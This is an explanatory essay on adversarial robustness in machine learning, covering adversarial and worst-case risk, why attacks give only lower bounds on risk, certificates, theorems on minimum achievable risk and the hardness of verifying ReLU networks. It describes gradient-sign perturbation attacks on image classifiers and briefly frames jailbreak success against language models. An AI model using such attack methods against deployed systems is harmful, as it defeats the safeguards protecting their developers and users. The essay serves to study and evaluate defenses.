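# Why defenses against adversarial attacks give no guarantee, and what a proven bound on adversarial risk would have to show

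## What adversarial risk is, and what it means to bound it

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system fail by choosing its input. An input that succeeds is called an adversarial example. The attacker has picked or altered it so that the model gives a wrong answer or, if the model is a chatbot, an output its developer has forbidden. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace the idea to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks, and researchers have been proposing and breaking defenses ever since. Adversarial risk is the rate at which a system fails when an attacker chooses its inputs.

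The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered the pixel values by 0.007 on the network's scale, the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

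Goodfellow and colleagues chose which way to move each pixel value by computing the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the network's error changes with each value, and keeping only the sign of each slope. The steps can be small because there are so many of them. A linear model scores an input $x$ by the weighted sum $w^\top x$. If the attacker moves each of $n$ input values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with $n$ even though each value moves by only $\epsilon$, and a photograph has many thousands of values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same attack. Attacks of this family still work. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) needed only basic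 techniques to alter images so that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 answered confidently about the wrong content.

In their NIST survey, Vassilev and colleagues observe that many defenses against adversarial attacks are empirical and "lack theoretical or provable guarantees". Developers adopt them because they appear to work in practice, but a new attack may defeat them. The survey's authors contrast this with cryptography, where proofs of security exist. This is a little generous to cryptography, since most ciphers in daily use rest on unproven assumptions about which computations are hard. Still, cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem assumed to be hard, while most machine-learning defenses lack even a conditional proof like this.

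The NIST claim is about missing proofs, so a defense could work well for years without contradicting it. Vassilev and colleagues defend adversarial testing before deployment because it can close off many lines of attack and raise the cost of a successful attack above what an attacker will spend. What a guarantee would add to such testing depends on what it guarantees and against which attackers.

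### The limits on the attacker

No defense holds against an attacker who may do anything. Someone who can swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, or rewrite the network's weights, can always get the label "gibbon". A threat model sets limits on which inputs the attacker may use, what they know, and how much effort they can spend. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

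For images, the attacker is usually limited to a maximum distance from the original. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm with budget $\epsilon$, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than $\epsilon$. A common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They still favor using them, arguing that the limits are precise and that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. However, a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against a realistic attacker. In other fields, distance may not matter at all. A disguised piece of malware, for example, can differ from the original by any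 amount as long as it still does its damage.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters and the defense. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. A serious test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. A defense that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box attackers with the same allowed inputs, but the reverse does not hold.

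### From expected risk to adversarial risk

Ordinary testing estimates how a model does on typical inputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, start from this quantity, the expected risk:

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $D$ is the distribution from which inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$ come, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows with the badness of the answer. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the error rate. Adversarial risk puts a maximum inside the average:

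$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)}\ell(m_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

The neighborhood $N_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of inputs that the threat model allows the attacker to substitute for $x$, and "sup" is in practice the maximum. $L$ is the average loss when an image is drawn at random and the attacker replaces it with the allowed version with the highest loss. If the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, a single misclassified point in the neighborhood makes the image count as a failure. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that no allowed change can turn into an error, is then $1-L$. The neighborhood has to be small enough that the label $y$ is correct for every point in it, since otherwise the formula would count right answers as errors.

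The maximum covers every allowed input, including those that no known method would find. The formula does not depend on what the attacker knows or how much time the attacker has. A company that keeps its model secret may suffer fewer successful attacks, but the secrecy does not change $L$. A guarantee against attackers with limited computing power, as in most of cryptography, would concern a different quantity.

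The definition can be adapted to language models. A forbidden request replaces the image, the set of all prompts an attacker may send in pursuit of that request replaces the neighborhood, and the loss is 1 if the model complies. $L$ is then the share of forbidden requests for which at least one allowed prompt works. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which some compute over attempts and others over target behaviors. Only the rate over target behaviors corresponds to $L$. If a model refuses 99 out of 100 attempts at every forbidden request, its success rate per attempt is 1%, but its adversarial risk is 1.

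Expected risk is easy to estimate from a few thousand random inputs, but the maximum over an attacker's allowed changes is much harder to estimate. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the attacker may change each by up to eight steps in either direction, there are up to $17^{3072}$ allowed versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst one. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it immediately.

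### What an attack measures

Defenses try to lower $L$ in several ways. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Input processing cleans or transforms each input before classification, for instance with a denoising network. Detection rejects inputs that show signs of tampering. Randomization varies the input or the model at random so that the attacker cannot predict the exact computation. One version, randomized smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and permits a proof about the result. Certified training shapes a network so that a proof procedure can bound its outputs over a whole neighborhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe defenses without such proofs as rarely more than best responses to particular attacks, which an attacker can defeat through a single undefended route.

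To find out how well a defense works, researchers put an actual attack in the place of the maximum. Let $f$ be the attack, a procedure that takes the model and a labeled input and returns one allowed input. Uesato and colleagues define the resulting figure, the attack-measured risk, as

$$\hat{L}(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),y)\big]$$

For each image, the loss at the point that $f$ returns cannot exceed the largest loss in the neighborhood. Averaging over images preserves the inequality, so $\hat{L}\le L$. Any attack that stays within the threat model, however weak, therefore gives a valid lower bound on adversarial risk, and a better attack gives a higher one. If the tester runs several attacks and counts an image as a failure whenever any of them succeeds on it, the resulting bound is at least as high as the one from the best single attack.

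The same inequality is the reason for distrust. The error rate on a random test set is an unbiased estimate of expected risk: it may come out too high or too low, and more images bring it closer to the truth. Attack-measured risk is biased downward. It misses the true value in one direction only, and a million further images under the same attack would leave the shortfall in place. Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall the model's obscurity to the attack:

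$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat{L}(\theta,f)$$

The name alludes to "security by obscurity", the practice of relying on an attacker's ignorance. A low measured risk may mean that the model has few adversarial examples, or that it has many that $f$ fails to find. Gradient masking produces this kind of obscurity. The defense hides or scrambles the slopes that most attacks follow, but the adversarial examples remain. The measured risk can then be far below the true risk, as Uesato and colleagues found when stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of several published defenses to near zero.

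In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, a network for recognizing handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples made by their one-step gradient method. After adversarial training, the error on such examples fell to 17.9%. This is a real improvement against that attack, but the test used the same method that had supplied the training examples. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing this way, because a model can adapt to one attack, for example by masking its gradients, and remain vulnerable to others. The experiment therefore showed that the trained network's adversarial risk was at least 17.9%, but set no upper limit on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the training itself also relies on an attack, which approximates the maximum in $L$ without solving for it.

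### Sampled inputs and the whole input space

Suppose that someone did compute the maximum exactly for every image in a test set. The result would still be about neighborhoods of those images. Uesato and colleagues separate adversarial risk from the worst-case risk, the largest loss over every input that the distribution $D$ can produce:

$$\sup_{(x,y)\in\text{supp}(D)}\ell(m_\theta(x),y)$$

Uesato and colleagues restrict each neighborhood to inputs that $D$ can produce, so the maximum loss within a neighborhood can never exceed the maximum over the whole space, and neither can an average of such maxima. Adversarial risk is therefore a lower bound on worst-case risk. If the loss is either 0 or 1, a single misclassified input makes the worst-case risk 1, even for a model whose adversarial risk is 0.05. Uesato and colleagues study adversarial risk because it is easier to handle, and because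 any guarantee for the whole space would also have to cover the neighborhoods. But worst-case risk is what matters for a system in which one catastrophic failure is too many.

Proofs about particular inputs have the same limit. A certificate is a proof that no change allowed by the threat model alters the model's output on a given input. A certificate for the panda photograph covers only pictures within $\epsilon$ of that photograph, not a photograph of another panda. Carlini and colleagues regard this as the key limitation of provable techniques, since users care about the other inputs. Some researchers aim instead for a global property. As Cullen and colleagues state it, for any two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other, the model must either give the same label or abstain on at least one of them. This property does not guarantee that the labels are correct, and a model could satisfy it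 by abstaining on every input.

An average can also hide the inputs that are easiest to attack. To test for this, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, picked training images near a boundary between two classes and replaced each correct label with the runner-up label. They trained a defended model on the altered data, then attacked these "canaries" to try to change the model's answers back to the original labels. In one setting, with adversarial training and canaries making up 1% of the data, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images, while the canary test succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries that the model had learned. The larger number does not estimate risk on natural images, because the canaries were deliberately mislabeled. But it does show that a model with a respectable average can be far easier to attack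 on some inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 images under a fixed threat model. It gets 100 wrong without any attack. A first attack causes errors on another 250 images and a second attack on 80 more, so the classifier is known to fail on 430. A proof procedure then certifies 350 of the remaining images. The other 220 are undecided because neither attack succeeded and the procedure produced no proof.

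Adversarial risk on this set is lowest if all 220 undecided images are in fact robust, and highest if every one of them has an adversarial example that both attacks missed:

$$0.43\le L\le 0.65$$

The upper figure is the certified risk, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong or that lack a certificate. It is valid only if the 350 certified answers are also correct, and any that are wrong belong among the 430. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would earn a certificate for all of them while being wrong about most.

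Tests like this seldom settle every image. Some of the 220 may be robust, because certificates are often conservative, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a loose one can fail to prove robustness that the model has. A better attack might break others. A third attack that broke 100 of the 220 would raise the lower bound to 0.53, while a sharper proof procedure that certified 50 would lower the upper bound to 0.60. The model's obscurity to the two attacks combined is between 0 and 0.22. Its obscurity to the first attack alone, which would have given a risk estimate of 0.35, is between 0.08 and 0.30.

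A paper based only on the attacks would report a robust accuracy of 57%, and one based only on the certificates would report 35%. As Jung and Szyller point out, one more adversarial example does not contradict an empirical robustness figure, which already allows for failures. But a single adversarial example inside the certified neighborhood of any of the 350 images would contradict the guarantee. These numbers describe the 1,000 images, and extending them to the population the test set was drawn from requires an allowance for sampling error.

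### Three meanings of "no solid lower bound"

Critics of a defense sometimes object that it has no solid lower bound. The phrase can express three quite different complaints.

It may be about the measured risk of one model. In that case "solid" is the wrong word, because a working attack gives a valid lower bound, though it may be loose. In the worked example, the true risk is at least 0.43, but it could be 0.44 or 0.65. A stronger attack would tighten the bound, and it needs to show only one bad input for each success.

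The complaint may instead be about the minimum achievable risk, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could have on a given task under a given threat model:

$$L^*=\inf_m L(m)$$

The symbol "inf" stands for the greatest lower bound, here over all possible classifiers $m$. No number of broken defenses can prove that $L^*$ is above zero, because the next classifier might do better. Proving it requires a theorem that covers every possible classifier for the task, including those nobody has built. If someone proved that $L^*$ is at least 0.1, no defense for that task could bring the risk below 0.1. The lack of such a theorem leaves the question open and gives no reason to think that low risk is attainable.

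Perhaps most often, the speaker wants assurance that robustness will not fall below some level. A lower bound on robustness gives an upper bound on risk. Vassilev and colleagues find that many mitigations lack this guarantee. Failed attacks, however many there are, cannot establish it, because it must cover every allowed input. In the worked example, the guarantee is the 0.65 figure, which comes entirely from the certificates.

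Upper and lower bounds are easy to confuse in the literature because many papers discuss robustness or accuracy instead of risk, which reverses the two terms. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to run adaptive attacks "to give an upper bound of robustness", which is equivalent to Uesato and colleagues' description of attacks as giving lower bounds on risk. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the certificates for classifiers give a "certified lower bound on classification accuracy", which is an upper bound on risk. Other papers measure robustness by the distance from an input to the nearest error, and a certified radius is a proven minimum for that distance. Zhang and colleagues refer to a lower bound on the attacker's capability, which does not reverse the terms because risk rises with that capability.

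| Evidence | Adversarial risk | Robust accuracy | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound |
| Certificates for correct answers | Upper bound | Lower bound | Lower bound |

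## Theorems on the lowest risk any classifier could have

Several theorems that bear on the minimum achievable risk $L^*$ appeared from 2018 onward, after attackers had broken many published defenses and researchers began to ask whether robust classifiers exist at all. Many of these theorems use the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, almost every input can be close to an error even when errors are very rare. Others start from pairs of inputs where no classifier can get both right, so a computer can calculate the minimum for an actual set of images.

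### Why errors lie close to almost everything

If points are spread evenly over the surface of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and one direction is "up", a point's height is one of its $n$ coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the typical height is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all points then lie in a thin band around the equator, and a short step takes almost any point in the lower half into the upper half. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound which implies that at least 94.8% of the sphere in 500 dimensions is in the upper half or within 0.1 of it, measured along the surface.

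An isoperimetric inequality extends this from the upper half to every set that covers half the sphere. Of all such sets, a hemisphere grows the least when one adds every point within a given distance. If the set is made of scattered patches, even more of the sphere lies within that distance of it. Mathematicians call this phenomenon concentration of measure.

A decent classifier errs on far less than half of its inputs, so the argument needs another step. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) supplies it for any concentrated space. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than $b$ from a set covering at least half of the space. In a concentrated space, $\alpha(b)$ falls quickly as $b$ grows. Suppose a classifier errs on a share $\delta$ of inputs, and choose a distance $b_1$ with $\alpha(b_1)<\delta$.

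1. Call an input safe if no error lies within $b_1$ of it, and suppose that safe inputs made up half the space or more.
2. By the definition of $\alpha$, all but a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of the space would then lie within $b_1$ of a safe input.
3. The errors take up more than $\alpha(b_1)$, so at least one error would lie within $b_1$ of a safe input, which contradicts the meaning of "safe".
4. Hence more than half the space lies within $b_1$ of an error. A further distance $b_2$ reaches all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$.

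The argument uses no property of the classifier except its error rate. Suppose that inputs have $n$ independent features and the classifier errs on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. By a classical inequality, at least $1-e^{-b^2/n}/\delta$ of inputs are then within $b$ feature changes of an error. With 10,000 features and a 1% error rate, an attacker who may change 304 features, about 3% of them, can make the classifier fail on 99% of inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues count a failure only if the answer is wrong for the altered input, since so many changes might also alter the correct answer. Their theorem shows that adversarial examples exist, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds attacks that find them in polynomial time.

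### Spheres and bell curves

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyze completely. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, which kept the correct answer the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. This is very close for this space, where the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

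Their theorem assumes points spread evenly over a sphere and a classifier with a nonzero error rate $\mu$. The average distance to the nearest error is then at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and cutting the error rate to one in 10 million raises it only to 0.23. Three quite different networks came close to the limit.

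However, a perfect classifier exists for the spheres. It compares a point's distance from the center with 1.15. With unlimited training data, one type of network in the study reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the same type of network still made no errors on 20 million samples, but 325 of the 500 coefficients defining its boundary were wrong and it had adversarial examples again. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the spheres from a graph linking points within a set distance of each other. So $L^*$ is zero against attacks along the sphere, and the theorem describes what follows when a classifier is imperfect.

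*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extends the argument to data in which each class satisfies a transport inequality, a condition that guarantees concentration. Normal distributions and many others with a single smooth peak satisfy it. Let $\sigma$ be the noise level of a class and $\delta$ the classifier's error rate on it. Robust accuracy starts to collapse at a Euclidean distance of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$, and at twice that distance it is at most $\delta$. For an error rate of 1%, these distances are 3.0 and 6.1 times the noise level.

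Dohmatob also gives a version for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with a critical budget smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Unlike the Euclidean result, this version cannot hold for every classifier. For example, suppose there are 10,000 independent normal features with $\sigma=1$, and a classifier errs exactly when the first feature exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The formula implies that robust accuracy is at most 1% once the attacker may change every feature by 0.061. But this classifier ignores the other 9,999 features, and moving the first by 0.061 raises the error rate only to about 1.2%.

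Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are concentrated. Dohmatob attacked a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and saw robust accuracy fall sharply past a threshold, as the theory would predict. This is weak evidence, because a poorly trained network could behave the same way on data without any concentration. Gilmer and colleagues tested MNIST more directly by constructing an artificial error set that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors at an average distance of 1.3, which is closer than any theorem based on the error rate alone could explain.

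### The unit cube

All the theorems so far start from a classifier that already makes errors, so they put no floor under $L^*$. Shafahi and colleagues instead assume that each class is widely spread. An image with $n$ values scaled to lie between 0 and 1 is a point in the unit cube. Let $U$ be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, with $U=1$ for a class spread evenly over all of it. Consider a class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. (At most one class can have more.) According to the theorem as printed, a random image from this class is either wrong already or within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of a point with a different label, with probability at least

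$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

At $\epsilon=1$ and $U=1$ this comes to 99.97%. The paper's own proof supports a slightly weaker figure. It limits the safe part of the cube to the tail of a normal curve beyond $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon$, then simplifies that tail with a formula containing $e^{-t^2}$ where the normal curve has $e^{-t^2/2}$. With the correct exponent the bound is

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

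At distance 1 and $U=1$, at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or can be attacked. This case is a little artificial, since a class that fills the whole cube overlaps with every other class, and half of it would be misclassified without any attack. With $U=2$, two classes could fill opposite halves of the cube, and a classifier could separate them perfectly. Even then, at least 98.6% of one of the classes could be attacked. If the classes are equally common, $L^*$ is at least 0.49, so in this case the theorem does give a lower bound on the risk.

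The lower bound on risk shrinks as $U$ grows. At distance 1 it reaches zero when $U$ is about 145, and the value for real images is probably far larger. If a class of 32-by-32 color images used only 99% of the range of each of its 3,072 values, it would fit into a fraction $0.99^{3072}$ of the cube, and $U$ would be at least $2.6\times10^{13}$. If it filled half of each range evenly, the bound would be zero up to a distance of about 26, in a cube whose longest diagonal is 55. Neighboring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, which concentrates the images near thin surfaces where $U$ may be infinite. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that nobody can know the exact limits for real image distributions.

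The result is even weaker for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. At the common perturbation budget of 8/255 and with $U=1$, the proof guarantees only that at least 53% of a class's inputs are misclassified or can be made so by an attack, compared with 50% before any attack.

A task's vulnerability depends on how its classes lie in the space, and high dimension alone is not enough to make it vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues imagined enlarging every MNIST digit by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Any classifier for the large images yields one for the small images, and vice versa, so the distance needed to fool every classifier grows in exact proportion to the size of the images. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a related objection to concentration arguments in general. The fact that most points in a class's region are near its edge has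 no bearing on natural images if those images all lie near the middle.

### Pairs that no classifier can get right together

Other work makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Two images from different classes conflict if the attacker can turn both into the same picture. Under a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, this happens when the images are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Any label the classifier gives the shared picture is wrong for at least one of the originals, so the classifier cannot be robust on both.

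Suppose a task consists of ten equally likely images, five of cats and five of dogs, and three cats each conflict with a different dog. Every classifier must fail on at least one image in each of the three pairs, so $L^*$ is at least 0.3. The pairs have to be disjoint, because if three dogs all conflicted with the same cat, a classifier could fail on only the cat.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for two equally common classes this reasoning gives the exact minimum. Match every cat with a dog, at a cost of 0 if they conflict and 1 if they do not, and let $C$ be the lowest possible average cost. Then

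$$L^*=\frac{1-C}{2}$$

If the example has at most three disjoint conflicts, two of the five matches cost 1, so $C=0.4$ and $L^*=0.3$. The formula also works for continuous distributions, where matching becomes optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto the other at the lowest cost. Unlike most concentration results, the formula doesn't assume that a classifier already makes errors, so it can give a positive minimum risk even when some classifier is perfect on unaltered inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further bounds from optimal transport theory.

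A classifier that answers at random does not escape. The proof, by Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, is short. Let $q_u$ and $q_v$ be the probabilities of a correct answer on two conflicting images after the worst allowed change. At the shared picture, the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. Neither $q_u$ nor $q_v$ can exceed the probability of its own label there, so

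$$q_u+q_v\le 1$$

Conversely, if a set of values between 0 and 1 meets this condition for every conflicting pair, some classifier achieves those values. A linear program can therefore find $L^*$ by choosing the values of $q$ that maximize the average chance of a correct answer, subject to these limits.

With more than two classes, the minimum risk can depend on larger groups of conflicting images as well as pairs. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit for every group of images from different classes that the attacker can turn into one common picture. For example, three equally likely images might come from three classes, each conflicting with the other two. If all three can become the same picture, their probabilities of being classified correctly under attack add up to at most 1, so the minimum risk is 2/3. If only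 pairs can become the same picture, a classifier can guess between the two possible labels for each shared picture, and the minimum risk is 1/2.

### The minimum for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, such as planes, birds and ships. Solving the full program for its whole training set is too expensive, so Dai and colleagues bounded the minimum from both sides. They got a lower bound by ignoring overlaps among larger groups of images and an upper bound from an estimate of how many images can be free of conflicts with one another. At small budgets the two nearly coincide. They compared the results with the best models on a leaderboard of certified defenses:

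| Training set | Euclidean budget | Minimum achievable risk | Risk of the best certified model, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The minimum risk on these images is also zero at the most common $\ell_\infty$ budget, 8/255. Changing each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so the budget of 2.0, where the minimum is zero, allows every such change. In 2019 Bhagoji and colleagues had similarly found that their $\ell_\infty$ bound for pairs of classes was almost always zero below a budget of 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any two images into the same mid-gray image.

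The certified risks in the last column may overstate the models' true risk, so the evidence for a real gap comes from attacks. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to train a robust network on three CIFAR-10 classes, and then attacked it. At a budget where the minimum risk was close to zero, the network's measured risk was slightly below 0.6, compared with 0.67 for a classifier that gives every image the same label.

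The minimums of zero apply to a finite list of images. The ideal classifier for that list can store every training image and give its label to everything nearby, but it would have no such knowledge of new photographs. The minimum for a random sample is also, on average, no higher than the minimum for the population, because a classifier can fit the chance features of the sample. A clearly positive minimum on the training set would therefore have been evidence of a limit for photographs in general. A minimum of zero is weaker evidence that no such limit exists, because conflicts might appear among a much larger number of images. It does show that the training images themselves don't make robustness impossible at these budgets.

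### Whether accuracy and robustness must trade off

Even if robust classifiers exist, they might have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. The best-known argument for this comes from a task that Tsipras and colleagues devised in 2018 and Dohmatob restates. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label 70% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features consist of normal noise with a small shift in the direction of the label. With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03 standard deviations, their average predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 standard deviations can reverse all the shifts, which reduces that accuracy to 0.1%.

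Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this by using the features differently. Any classifier that errs on a share $\delta$ of ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most $7\delta/3$, so one with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 2.3% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also can't exceed ordinary accuracy, $1-\delta$. As $\delta$ grows, the first limit rises and the second falls, and they meet at 70% when $\delta=0.3$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this maximum, scoring 70% with or without the attack. So $L^*$ is 0.3, although a classifier can be almost perfect when nobody attacks.

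The proof is sound, but it covers only one task. In their 2019 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues worked out when the trade-off arises for two classes with normal distributions of the same shape. If the attacker's distance measure matches the shape of the data, the same classifier is best at every budget and there is no trade-off. The minimum risk still rises with the budget. With class centers two standard deviations from the midpoint, it goes from 2.3% without an attack to 15.9% at a budget of one standard deviation and 50% at two. A trade-off appears when the two shapes differ. For example, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can erase every feature whose shift is smaller than the budget while only weakening the others, so the best classifier has to drop features that would have helped on ordinary inputs. This happens in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

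On the spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, accuracy and robustness instead improve together, because the only way to push errors farther away is to make fewer of them. For the CIFAR-10 training images, the minimum adversarial risk is zero at the budgets in the table, so a trade-off between the two is not inevitable. A classifier with no adversarial risk also makes no ordinary errors, because each image's neighborhood includes the unaltered image. Training methods may still sacrifice accuracy for robustness, but on those images the loss of accuracy would come from the methods or the networks.

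### The objection from human vision

If human vision has low adversarial risk, then $L^*$ is low for the tasks people do well, because $L^*$ cannot exceed the risk of any existing classifier. The evidence that human vision has low risk, however, consists of failed attacks. People still see a panda in the altered photograph that GoogLeNet labeled a gibbon, but that photograph was altered to fool a neural network, and nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain. As with machines, failed attacks give no upper bound on a person's risk.

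The objection can be made stronger without relying on facts about eyes or brains. If the original label stays correct throughout every image's neighborhood, as adversarial risk requires, then a classifier that always gives the correct label has no adversarial risk, and $L^*$ is zero by definition. A theorem can therefore establish a positive minimum only if the budget is large enough to move some inputs into another class, as with the cube at distance 1, or if the labels are partly random, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

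Even so, people are not robust on every picture. One can blend a panda into a gibbon in 32 steps, none of which changes any pixel value by more than 8/255. The viewer's answer has to change at some step, and on a picture next to that point the viewer is as open to attack as a machine. Concentration would be a serious obstacle for photographs if most of them lay that close to a change of class. In the CIFAR-10 training set, a minimum risk of zero at budget 2.0 means that no two images from different classes are within a distance of 4.

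## Theorems on the difficulty of checking models and filtering inputs

A minimum achievable risk of zero means that a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't provide a way to recognize one. Suppose a company has trained a network with no adversarial examples near its test images. To prove this, the company must rule out every allowed change to every image, and there are strong reasons to believe that no method can do so quickly for every network. Developers of language models face a related problem when they use a filter to block dangerous prompts or answers. Some theorems about these problems apply to every model of a certain kind. Others prove only that at least one problematic model exists, and the models people actually use may not resemble it.

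### Checking a network of ReLU units

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$, so it passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that questions about such networks can be as hard as 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause has at least one true part.

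Checking a proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem is easy, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means a fast method for solving it would give us one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

The proof turns any formula into a network:

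1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes $1-c$.
2. For each clause, a ReLU helps to compute $y=1-\max(0,\,1-(q_1+q_2+q_3))$, where the $q$'s are the values of its three parts. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if all are false.
3. The network's output is the sum of these results. With $n$ clauses, it reaches $n$ only if every clause is true.

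A program that could quickly tell whether any input brings the output to $n$ would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. But inputs can be fractions, and three inputs of 1/3 would also satisfy "a or b or c". To exclude fractions, Katz and colleagues compute $\max(0,\epsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\epsilon)$ for each input $x$ and require the result to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. As printed, this excludes nothing, because every $x$ from 0 to 1 meets the condition. Requiring the result to equal $\epsilon$ leaves only $x=0$ and $x=1$, which repairs the proof. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fixes another gap by proving that whenever a solution exists, at least one is short enough to write down and check.

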